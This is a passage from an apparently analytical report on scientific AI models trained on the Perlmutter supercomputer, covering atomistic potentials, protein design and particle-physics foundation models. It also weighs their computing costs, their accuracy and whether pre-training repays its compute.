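Allegro also complicates attempts to measure how much of Perlmutter's work is AI. It is both a simulation and a neural network, and it does most of its matrix multiplication on the tensor cores in TF32, a reduced-precision format that made it 2.7 times as fast with almost no change in accuracy. It keeps its weights in FP32 and uses FP64 only to add up the atomic energies at the end. Austin and colleagues assumed that simulations rarely use TF32 when they counted all of Perlmutter's tensor-core activity as FP64. Allegro is an exception, though one program doesn't show how common such exceptions are.

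### HydraGNN

Allegro's protein model was trained on one dataset. *Exascale Multi-Task Graph Foundation Models for Imbalanced, Multi-Fidelity Atomistic Data* (Lupo Pasini, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a HydraGNN model trained on 16 public datasets covering organic molecules, crystals, catalysts and polymers. Together, the datasets contain 467 million structures spanning more than 85 elements.

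Combining the datasets is difficult because their creators used different approximations to quantum mechanics, which can give different energies for the same structure. HydraGNN handles this by sharing most of its processing across all the data and then splitting into 16 output networks, one for each dataset. For a new material, a small additional network uses the chemical composition to weight each of the 16 predictions.

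The training ran on Frontier. Lupo Pasini and colleagues first searched for a good network design in ten runs, each using 8,192 GPUs for six hours, or about 490,000 GPU-hours in total. They then trained four finalists on 16,384 GPUs. The winning design, PaiNN, had a higher error in the search than two of the other designs, but was the only finalist to complete 100 passes over the data in the time available.

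On Perlmutter they measured only how training speeds up with more GPUs. They divided a fixed set of 102,400 structures among increasing numbers of GPUs, and the speed rose almost in proportion up to 2,048 GPUs, when each GPU had just 50 structures. This near-proportional speedup continued up to 6,144 GPUs on Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory, but only up to 1,024 on Frontier. The limit was lower on Frontier because its GPUs finish their share of the calculation sooner, so communication takes up more of the total time.

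HydraGNN's best-known result also comes from Frontier, where it predicted the energies and forces of 1.1 billion structures in 50 seconds on 9,300 nodes, using about 1,000 GPU-hours. DFT would take 6.7 years on the same nodes if each structure needed 30 minutes on one node. The real time for DFT varies widely with the number of atoms and the settings, and Lupo Pasini and colleagues offer the comparison only as an illustration.

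Under the same assumption of 30 minutes per calculation, the million DFT calculations used to train Allegro would have taken 500,000 node-hours, while the training itself took a week on one GPU. SPICE's molecules are small, so the real figure was probably much lower, but producing the data can easily be the largest of the three jobs.

### Errors on unfamiliar chemistry

Potentials are most reliable on structures that resemble their training data. Allegro's average force error was 0.026 eV/Å on SPICE molecules held back from training. That figure may not apply to the HIV shell, because SPICE contains no structures of that size, and the quantum calculation needed to check the error is too slow to run. Allegro also leaves out direct electrical forces between atoms more than 4 Å apart, which can matter in proteins. Musaelian and colleagues say these forces would be straightforward to add.

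Lupo Pasini and colleagues recently tested UMA, a broadly trained potential from Meta, on several materials without further training and found that its errors varied widely. Its energy error was about 0.0003 eV per atom for a magnesium oxide surface and 0.10 eV per atom for an alloy of five metals. After fine-tuning, HydraGNN had a smaller energy error for the alloy, 0.02 eV per atom, but its force errors were much larger than UMA's on most of these materials. For a zeolite, a porous mineral, HydraGNN's force error was 2.0 eV/Å, which would make a simulation useless for most purposes, while UMA's was 0.08 eV/Å.

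Their comparisons with fine-tuned versions of other models are less informative. Fine-tuning raised UMA's energy error on the small molecule uracil from 0.064 to 5.07 eV. Additional training on the molecule being tested should not normally make the error about 80 times larger, so the training settings were probably unsuitable.

These results suggest that a low average error on a benchmark is a poor reason to trust a potential on a new material. It is safer to run DFT on a sample of structures from the new simulation and add them to the training data if the errors are large. Musaelian and colleagues describe a way to automate part of this by using the network's uncertainty to choose the structures.

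### Open Catalyst and BonDNet

Open Catalyst, a project begun by Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, publishes DFT calculations of molecules on catalyst surfaces. Its three datasets supply about 151 million of HydraGNN's structures, almost a third. Perlmutter's clearest connection to this work is Brandon Wood, the former NESAP postdoc, but that connection doesn't establish how much of the data generation or training, if any, ran on Perlmutter.

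BonDNet, a graph neural network from Berkeley researchers, predicts the energy needed to break a chemical bond. It doesn't predict forces, so it can't be used to run simulations. The original model came out around the beginning of 2021, before Perlmutter's GPUs were in use, so any NERSC computing for it must have been done on an older machine such as Cori.

### Designing proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Structure prediction means working out the shape from the amino acid sequence, while protein design means finding a sequence that should produce a desired shape or function.

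Baker's team has used 1.5 million GPU-hours on Perlmutter since 2021 and published at least eight major papers acknowledging NERSC, according to Ball's article on NERSC's website, *David Baker Wins Nobel Prize for Chemistry*. Over roughly three years, that averages below 1% of the machine's capacity. Ball doesn't name the papers or say how the team split its hours between training models and designing proteins.

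The funding note for *Generalized biomolecular modeling and design with RoseTTAFold All-Atom* (Krishna, Wang and Ahern, 2024) acknowledges NERSC for access to Perlmutter and Microsoft for cloud computing credits. The note, reproduced in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *An AI-Based Biomolecular Structure Prediction & Design Tool*, does not specify which computations ran on Perlmutter and which ran in the cloud.

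RoseTTAFold All-Atom predicts the structures of proteins together with other molecules, such as DNA and drugs. For the other molecules, the user enters each atom's element, chemical bonds and handedness. The network starts with disconnected amino acids, DNA or RNA bases, and atoms, and moves them into a physically plausible arrangement. Krishna and colleagues then adapted the network for design and used it to build proteins around three small molecules, including heme, the iron-containing molecule that carries oxygen in blood. They confirmed designs with binding measurements and X-ray crystallography.

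The design version builds on RFdiffusion, which Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023), in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, describe in detail. They thank Microsoft and Amazon for cloud computing and don't mention NERSC, so their results are evidence about the method and not about Perlmutter. To design a protein that attaches to a chosen target, such as a virus protein, they proceeded as follows:

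1. They trained a network on known protein structures to which they had added random noise in up to 200 steps. The network learned to recover the original structure.
2. For a new design, they gave the network the target's structure, marked the spot where the new protein should attach, and placed amino acids nearby at random positions and angles.
3. The network predicted a finished protein from this noise. The program moved the amino acids a small part of the way toward the prediction, added a little new noise and repeated the process, typically 200 times.
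4. This gave the path of the protein's backbone but not its sequence. A second network, ProteinMPNN, proposed sequences that should fold into that shape, usually eight per backbone.
5. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, predicted the shape and binding of each design. The team kept those with confident predictions.
6. They put genes for the best designs into bacteria, collected the proteins and measured whether they attached to the target.

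The success rate in the laboratory depended heavily on the task:

| Goal | Designs tested | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Attach to one of five target proteins | 475 | About 90 (19%) |
| Attach to the cancer-related protein MDM2, using a known binding fragment | 96 | 55 (57%) |
| Hold a nickel ion between four identical chains | 36 | 18 (50%) |
| Assemble into a symmetric group of chains | 608 | At least 87 (14%) |
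| Assemble into a 20-sided shell | 48 | 1 (2%) |

The 19% success rate is roughly 100 times that of the group's earlier method on the same targets. Watson and colleagues attribute about a tenfold gain to RFdiffusion and another tenfold to filtering the designs with AlphaFold2. A design counted as a success if it produced a signal at least half as strong as that of a known binder, at a fairly high concentration of the designed protein. Many of the 90 successful designs would therefore need improvement to be useful as drugs, although the best bound tightly without it.

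Enzymes are harder to design because they have to drive a chemical reaction as well as bind a molecule. In *De novo design of luciferases using deep learning*, Yeh, Norn and colleagues (2023) used an earlier design method from the same group to make enzymes that produce light. In the first round, 3 of 7,648 designs worked, compared with 2 of 46 in the second, which targeted a different molecule. The success rate rose about a hundredfold, though the second rate is very uncertain because it is based on only two successes. The rate improved partly because ProteinMPNN chose better sequences and partly because the first round had shown which arrangement of the active site worked.

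The group has since introduced a newer design model in *De novo Design of All-atom Biomolecular Interactions with RFdiffusion3* (Butcher, Krishna and colleagues, 2025). The Institute for Protein Design's *Custom computing for the next generation of protein design* (2026) describes work with NVIDIA to speed up the group's software.

Protein design uses a supercomputer very differently from Allegro. Each design is independent, so the processors don't need to communicate, and a fast network between nodes is of little benefit. A cloud service or another supercomputer can do the same work. *Deep learning for new protein design* (2023), from the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), reports that Baker's group used the center's Frontera supercomputer for one study of between 2 and 6 million designs. Because the group moves between machines easily, its overall output is a poor measure of what Perlmutter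 contributed.

The same caution applies to Baker's share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, awarded for computational protein design. The Royal Swedish Academy's description begins with a 2003 protein unlike any in nature, and TACC's *Frontera-supported Protein Design Nets Chemistry Nobel Prize* (2024) traces the prize to Rosetta, software that Baker's group developed in the early 2000s. Perlmutter's first GPUs arrived 18 years after that protein, so the machine had no part in the original breakthrough. It may have helped with some of the group's later proteins, which the Academy also praises.

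## Do scientific foundation models repay their training cost?

A scientific foundation model takes a lot of computing time to pre-train and little to adapt, so it is worth training only if enough later tasks use it. Particle physics models trained on Perlmutter improve results greatly on tasks with little data and slightly where data is plentiful. The savings in computing time are less impressive. One 2026 model would probably have to replace more than a thousand separately trained models to save as many GPU-hours as its own training used.

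If pre-training takes P GPU-hours, training a separate model for each task takes S, and fine-tuning the foundation model takes F, then the GPU-hours saved by fine-tuning offset those spent on pre-training after N = P / (S − F) tasks. This formula leaves out any gain in accuracy, which can be worth more than the GPU-hours.

### Jets and OmniLearn

Quarks and gluons, the particles inside protons, never appear alone in a detector. When a collision knocks one loose, it turns into a narrow spray of other particles called a jet. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN try to identify the particle that started each jet. Top quarks, the heaviest known elementary particles, often leave jets with three prongs. Ordinary quarks and gluons produce far more jets, so mistaking even a small fraction of these for top-quark jets can result in more false top-quark jets than real ones.

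Mikuni and Nachman (2025), in *A Method to Simultaneously Facilitate All Jet Physics Tasks*, describe OmniLearn, a network with about 2 million weights that they trained on 128 Perlmutter GPUs. It learned from 100 million simulated jets of ten types. Because a simulation records what started each jet, the correct labels come free, which isn't true of most text or photographs. For each jet, training went like this:

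1. The network received the momentum and direction of up to 150 particles, along with their types. A fifth of the time the program hid the types, so that the network would also work on datasets that lack them.
2. The main part of the network, called the body, compared each particle with its ten nearest neighbors and then with all the others.
3. One output network, or head, used the result to name the type of jet.
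4. The program added random noise to a copy of the jet and passed it through the same body. A second head learned to predict how to remove the noise. Repeating this from pure noise generates a new jet, as RFdiffusion does for proteins.
5. The first head also tried to classify the noisy copy. Its mistakes counted for less when there was more noise.

Training minimized the sum of these errors, so the body had to learn features useful for both classifying and generating. Mikuni and Nachman chose these two goals because most uses of machine learning on jets are versions of one or the other. To adapt the model, they kept the body, replaced layers that didn't fit the new task, and trained the whole network again, changing the body more slowly than the rest.

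The table compares OmniLearn with the same network trained from scratch. Some of the results come from an earlier short paper, *Solving Key Challenges in Collider Physics with Foundation Models* (Mikuni and Nachman, 2024). Each score is the number of unwanted jets for every one the network wrongly accepts, so higher is better. The network is set to keep 30% of the wanted jets in the first row and 50% in the others.

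| Task | Training examples | From scratch | OmniLearn | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find top quarks, simplified detector | 1.2 million | 1,318 | 2,647 | 101% |
| Find top quarks, full simulation of the ATLAS detector | 4 million | 146.5 | 172.1 | 17% |
| The same | 40 million | 201.4 | 207.3 | 3% |
| Tell apart two simulations of electron–proton collisions | 5 million | 2.467 | 2.470 | 0.1% |

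The ATLAS rows matter most in practice because fully simulating a detector is slow. With 4 million examples, OmniLearn beat the best previously published model, which had used all 40 million and scored 153.7. But OmniLearn's network did better still when trained from scratch on all 40 million, so pre-training made up for some of the missing simulations, but far fewer than 90% of them.

In the last row, pre-training brought no real gain in accuracy, but training finished 3.5 times faster. Faster training can matter a good deal in unfolding, which corrects a measurement for detector distortions, because a full uncertainty estimate can require tens of thousands of networks. OmniLearn halved the training time in a test of unfolding. It is hard to say whether such savings exceed the computing time spent on pre-training, because the published training details give the number of GPUs but not the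 hours. The number of passes through the data is also unclear. Mikuni and Nachman allowed up to 200, while *Explicit or Implicit?* (2026) gives the number as 20.

### OmniLearned

The successor, OmniLearned, trained on just over a billion jets from seven datasets, including 125 million from real collisions. In *OmniLearned*, Bhimji, Harris and colleagues (2025) also gave the network physical quantities for each pair of particles, such as their combined mass, which a network has trouble learning to compute. They trained three sizes, with about 3 million, 58 million and over 400 million weights, on 32 to 512 Perlmutter GPUs.

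On the simplified top-quark test, the small model scored 2,167 when trained from scratch and the medium one only 1,861, presumably because 1.2 million jets are too few for 58 million weights. After pre-training, scores rose with model size, from 2,637 for the small model to 3,208 for the medium and 3,486 for the large. The small model was no better than the original OmniLearn, despite ten times as much pre-training data, so the extra data seems to have helped only with a larger network.

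A second test, identifying jets from bottom quarks, used 168 million simulated ATLAS jets. Pre-training improved the small model's rejection of the most common background by 14% and the medium model's by 5%. The medium model trained from scratch already beat ATLAS's existing method by 62%, so most of the improvement over that method came from the new network design. Pre-training also cut the medium model's training steps by more than half.

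Bhimji and colleagues then searched real data from CMS, another LHC detector, for top quarks without specifying them as the target. Only about 0.1% of the jets came from top quarks. The pre-trained models found them, while models trained from scratch had marginal or no sensitivity. This is encouraging, but an unknown particle would be a harder test, because the pre-training data included these same CMS jets and millions of labeled simulated top quarks.

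OmniLearned has also been used outside particle physics. *OmniMol* (2026) adapts it to molecular dynamics, and Berkeley Lab reports benefits in cosmology. The mechanism isn't well understood, but Vinicius Mikuni suggests that a network must learn much about the general structure of data before it can learn a particular subject, and that this general knowledge may transfer to other subjects.

### A model of whole collisions

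A jet is only part of a collision, which may also produce electrons, muons and undetected neutrinos. *Foundation model for particle collision data analysis* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced EveNet, a model with about 20 million weights that takes the whole collision as input. The paper first appeared in January 2026, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in October. The researchers pre-trained EveNet on 500 million simulated collisions using 512 Perlmutter GPUs.

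The pre-training had two stages. In the first, the program masked some of the objects in each collision with noise, and the network reconstructed them from the rest. The chance of masking rose from 30% to 100% during training, so by the end the network had to generate complete collisions with no unmasked objects to work from. The second stage started from the weights of the first and trained the network on three tasks together: reconstructing masked objects, identifying which of ten physical processes had occurred, and predicting the momentum of the invisible neutrinos.

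Both stages together took roughly 10^5 GPU-hours, or about eight days on 512 GPUs. That is 0.16% of what Perlmutter can supply in a year and two and a half times the initial 40,000 GPU-hours that NERSC's 2026 call offered a project. The total is close to the 89,600 GPU-hours used for FourCastNet 3 and far less than the 490,000 that HydraGNN's design search used on Frontier. It excludes the simulations, in which Hsu and colleagues generated about 3 billion collisions and kept one in six.

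Fine-tuning typically takes between a few and tens of GPU-hours. A project in the 2026 call could fine-tune EveNet 2,000 times at 20 GPU-hours each, but couldn't have pre-trained it once. This helps groups without large allocations, whether or not total computing time falls.

The total is harder to recover. In one search, training from scratch needed about three times as many steps as fine-tuning. If fine-tuning takes 10 GPU-hours and training from scratch takes 30, each task saves 20, and the savings equal the compute used for pre-training after 5,000 tasks. On another task the ratio was close to ten, which would lower the number to about 1,100. Physicists sometimes train many models for a single search (the first one needed a model for each of 121 combinations of particle masses), but it would take many research groups to reach these totals.

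The stronger argument for EveNet is its accuracy. Hsu and colleagues scored each search by dividing the share of the signal kept by the square root of the share of the background kept. A network that keeps 40% of the signal and 1% of the background scores 0.4 / √0.01 = 4, so the signal stands out about four times as clearly as before. On a hypothetical Higgs boson decay that was absent from the pre-training data, EveNet scored 4.1, compared with 1.6 for a model trained from scratch. With 10,000 training events, EveNet scored 1.7, which was higher than the score of the model trained from scratch with 300,000.

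The advantage of pre-training shrank with more data in a measurement of quantum entanglement between pairs of top quarks. With about 15,000 training events, pre-training cut the relative uncertainty from 5.58% to 3.88%. With 1.5 million, the uncertainty was 3.33% for the pre-trained model and 3.44% to 3.55% for the alternatives.

Training the same large network from scratch is a rather weak baseline for tasks with little data, since physicists would normally choose a simpler method. In the search over 121 mass combinations, EveNet was on average 50% more sensitive than the same network trained from scratch, but only 20% more sensitive than XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees. The results were similar when Hsu and colleagues looked for a known particle, the upsilon, in real CMS data. EveNet found it with a significance of 7.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.5 for the version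 trained from scratch and 6.4 for an earlier, simpler analysis.

### What to train on first

EveNet's two pre-training stages didn't contribute equally. On the entanglement task with little data, a model pre-trained only with masking had an uncertainty of 6.20%, worse than a model trained from scratch. In the upsilon search, masking alone was nearly as good as the full pre-training.

Elsharkawy, Birk and colleagues studied this more systematically on Perlmutter in *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science* (June 2026). They pre-trained versions of OmniLearned at three model sizes on all seven combinations of three tasks: classifying jets, generating jets and filling in masked particles. They then fine-tuned each version to find top quarks and to generate jets.

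Pre-training on classification alone worked best for finding top quarks when all 1.2 million labeled jets were available. With only 10,000 labeled jets, pre-training on classification and masking worked best at every model size. Pre-training only on generation never clearly beat training from scratch on this task, and sometimes did worse. Pre-training improved jet generation in the small and medium models only if it included generation. A medium model pre-trained only on classification did worse on most measures than one trained from scratch. These results support OmniLearn's original choice to train on both classification and generation, since neither prepares a network well for the other.

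Longer pre-training didn't always help either. In the medium models that Elsharkawy and colleagues tracked over time, performance on top quarks peaked well before pre-training finished. More pre-training data also made little difference to the smallest model when it had only 10,000 jets for fine-tuning, except after pure masking. A team that judges pre-training only by the pre-training error could therefore use GPU-hours that don't improve results on later tasks.

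### Does more scale help?

Developers of language models plan large training runs with scaling laws, which are formulas that are fitted to small runs and predict the error of larger ones. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, looked for such laws in weather forecasting. They trained a plain transformer to predict ERA5 six hours ahead. They gave it few features specific to weather so that the results would reflect size more than design.

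A fixed budget of FLOPs can train a large model on few examples or a small one on many. Subramanian and colleagues trained 15 models, with 0.7 million to 457 million weights, at budgets from 6×10^16 to 6×10^19 FLOPs. At each budget, plotting error against model size gave a U-shaped curve, with the best size at its lowest point.

Normally each point on such a curve needs its own training run, because the learning rate (how much the weights change at each step) follows a schedule set in advance. Subramanian and colleagues kept the rate constant and lowered it only in the last 5% of training. They could then resume from the weights saved before the rate was lowered and train to the next budget, so 15 models yielded 57 results.

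The best model size grew as C^0.584 and the number of examples as C^0.431, where C is the computing budget. With ten times the computation, the best model is therefore 3.8 times as large and sees 2.7 times as many examples. The first four sizes below were calculated by applying the size exponent backwards from the projected 379 million weights.

| Budget (FLOPs) | Best size on the fitted line (weights) |
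|---|---|
| 6×10^16 | 2.6 million |
| 6×10^17 | 10 million |
| 6×10^18 | 39 million |
| 6×10^19 | 148 million |
| 3×10^20 (projected) | 379 million |
| 2.25×10^21 (projected) | 1.23 billion |

Results at individual budgets differ somewhat from the line. At 6×10^19 FLOPs, the trained model closest to the best size had 204 million weights. It trained in about six hours on 32 A100s, and with some training on multi-step forecasts it roughly matched GraphCast, a leading Google DeepMind model from 2023. Subramanian and colleagues estimate that GraphCast used more than ten times as many FLOPs.

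They then trained models with 385 million and 1.24 billion weights at the two projected budgets. A model near the best size at 3×10^19 FLOPs had an error of 0.0068, and the trend implies errors of about 0.004 and 0.003 for the two larger runs, but both leveled off at around 0.005.

Subramanian and colleagues think the most likely cause is a shortage of data. Their training set has only about 333,000 hourly maps, so training repeated it about six times for the 385-million-parameter model and 14 times for the 1.24-billion-parameter model. Both models came close to the predicted error on the training maps but not on new ones, a sign of overfitting. Stronger measures against overfitting narrowed the gap between the largest model's errors on training and new maps, but didn't lower its error on new maps.

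They also suggest that the data's resolution in space and time may set a limit. This is more speculative, since they didn't repeat the scaling study with finer or more varied data and can't rule out that better training settings would have helped. The two runs show that the simple trend failed in this setup, but don't establish a ceiling for weather models in general.

All of the runs used A100s. Subramanian and colleagues thank both NERSC, for Perlmutter, and Oak Ridge, but don't say which runs used which center's machines. They probably did most of the work on Perlmutter, because the hardware they describe matches its nodes and Oak Ridge's Frontier uses AMD chips. The scaling runs took about 4,000 GPU-hours, tests of training settings about 2,000 and the largest model about 5,000. Even with the 385-million-parameter model included, the study would fit well within the 40,000 GPU-hours of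 the 2026 call. A team planning a run the size of EveNet's could do a similar study first.

Particle physicists can simulate more collisions when they need more data, whereas there is only one historical record of the weather. Even so, Wahid Bhimji of NERSC told Berkeley Lab in April 2026 that training data, not computing power, was the current limit on models like OmniLearned.

### Very large models

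If a team does have enough data for a much bigger model, it must decide how to split the work among GPUs. *Comprehensive Performance Modeling and System Design Insights for Foundation Models* (Subramanian, Rrapaj and colleagues, 2024) describes a program written at NERSC that estimates the fastest split without running the training. For every operation in a transformer, the program counts the arithmetic, the data read from memory and the data sent between GPUs. It converts these counts to time using the speeds of the chips and network, then tries every split and picks the fastest one that fits in memory.

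One study compared a language model with a trillion weights to a transformer for high-resolution scientific data. The language model's main difficulty is its number of weights, and it needs an especially fast network only at the scale of pre-training. The scientific model has to handle very long inputs, whose intermediate results fill the GPUs' memory. It therefore needs its inputs split in an additional way, and it benefits from large memory and fast links at smaller scales too. The weather study had the same memory problem. One forecast map became 64,800 tokens, and each map had to be split between two GPUs even though the model had only 204 million weights. The comparison's estimates are theoretical best cases, so they are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting exact training times.

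Subramanian and colleagues cite an estimate that the trillion-weight language model would need 3,072 A100s for 84 days, or 6.2 million GPU-hours. That is a tenth of Perlmutter's yearly supply and about 60 times as much as EveNet. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) reports that Aurora, a much larger supercomputer, would need around 200 days to train a model like GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so matching a current model would be harder.

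The National Academies conclude that the department should not compete directly in general-purpose models. Leading companies each back their efforts with $10 billion to more than $75 billion, while Frontier and Aurora together cost about $1.7 billion. A 200-day training run is possible in principle, but it would displace most of the machine's scientific work, and companies already sell such models. The committee does want the department to build its own scientific models, because it doesn't expect private companies to meet the government's needs in science and national security.

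It lists five advantages the department has for this: its computational scientists, its large computers, its experimental facilities, its ability to take on long and risky projects, and data that others can't easily reproduce. The models in this section relied mainly on the first two. Their data came from public simulation software, CERN, the H1 experiment in Germany and the European weather center, so these models are little help in judging how much the department's own data would add.
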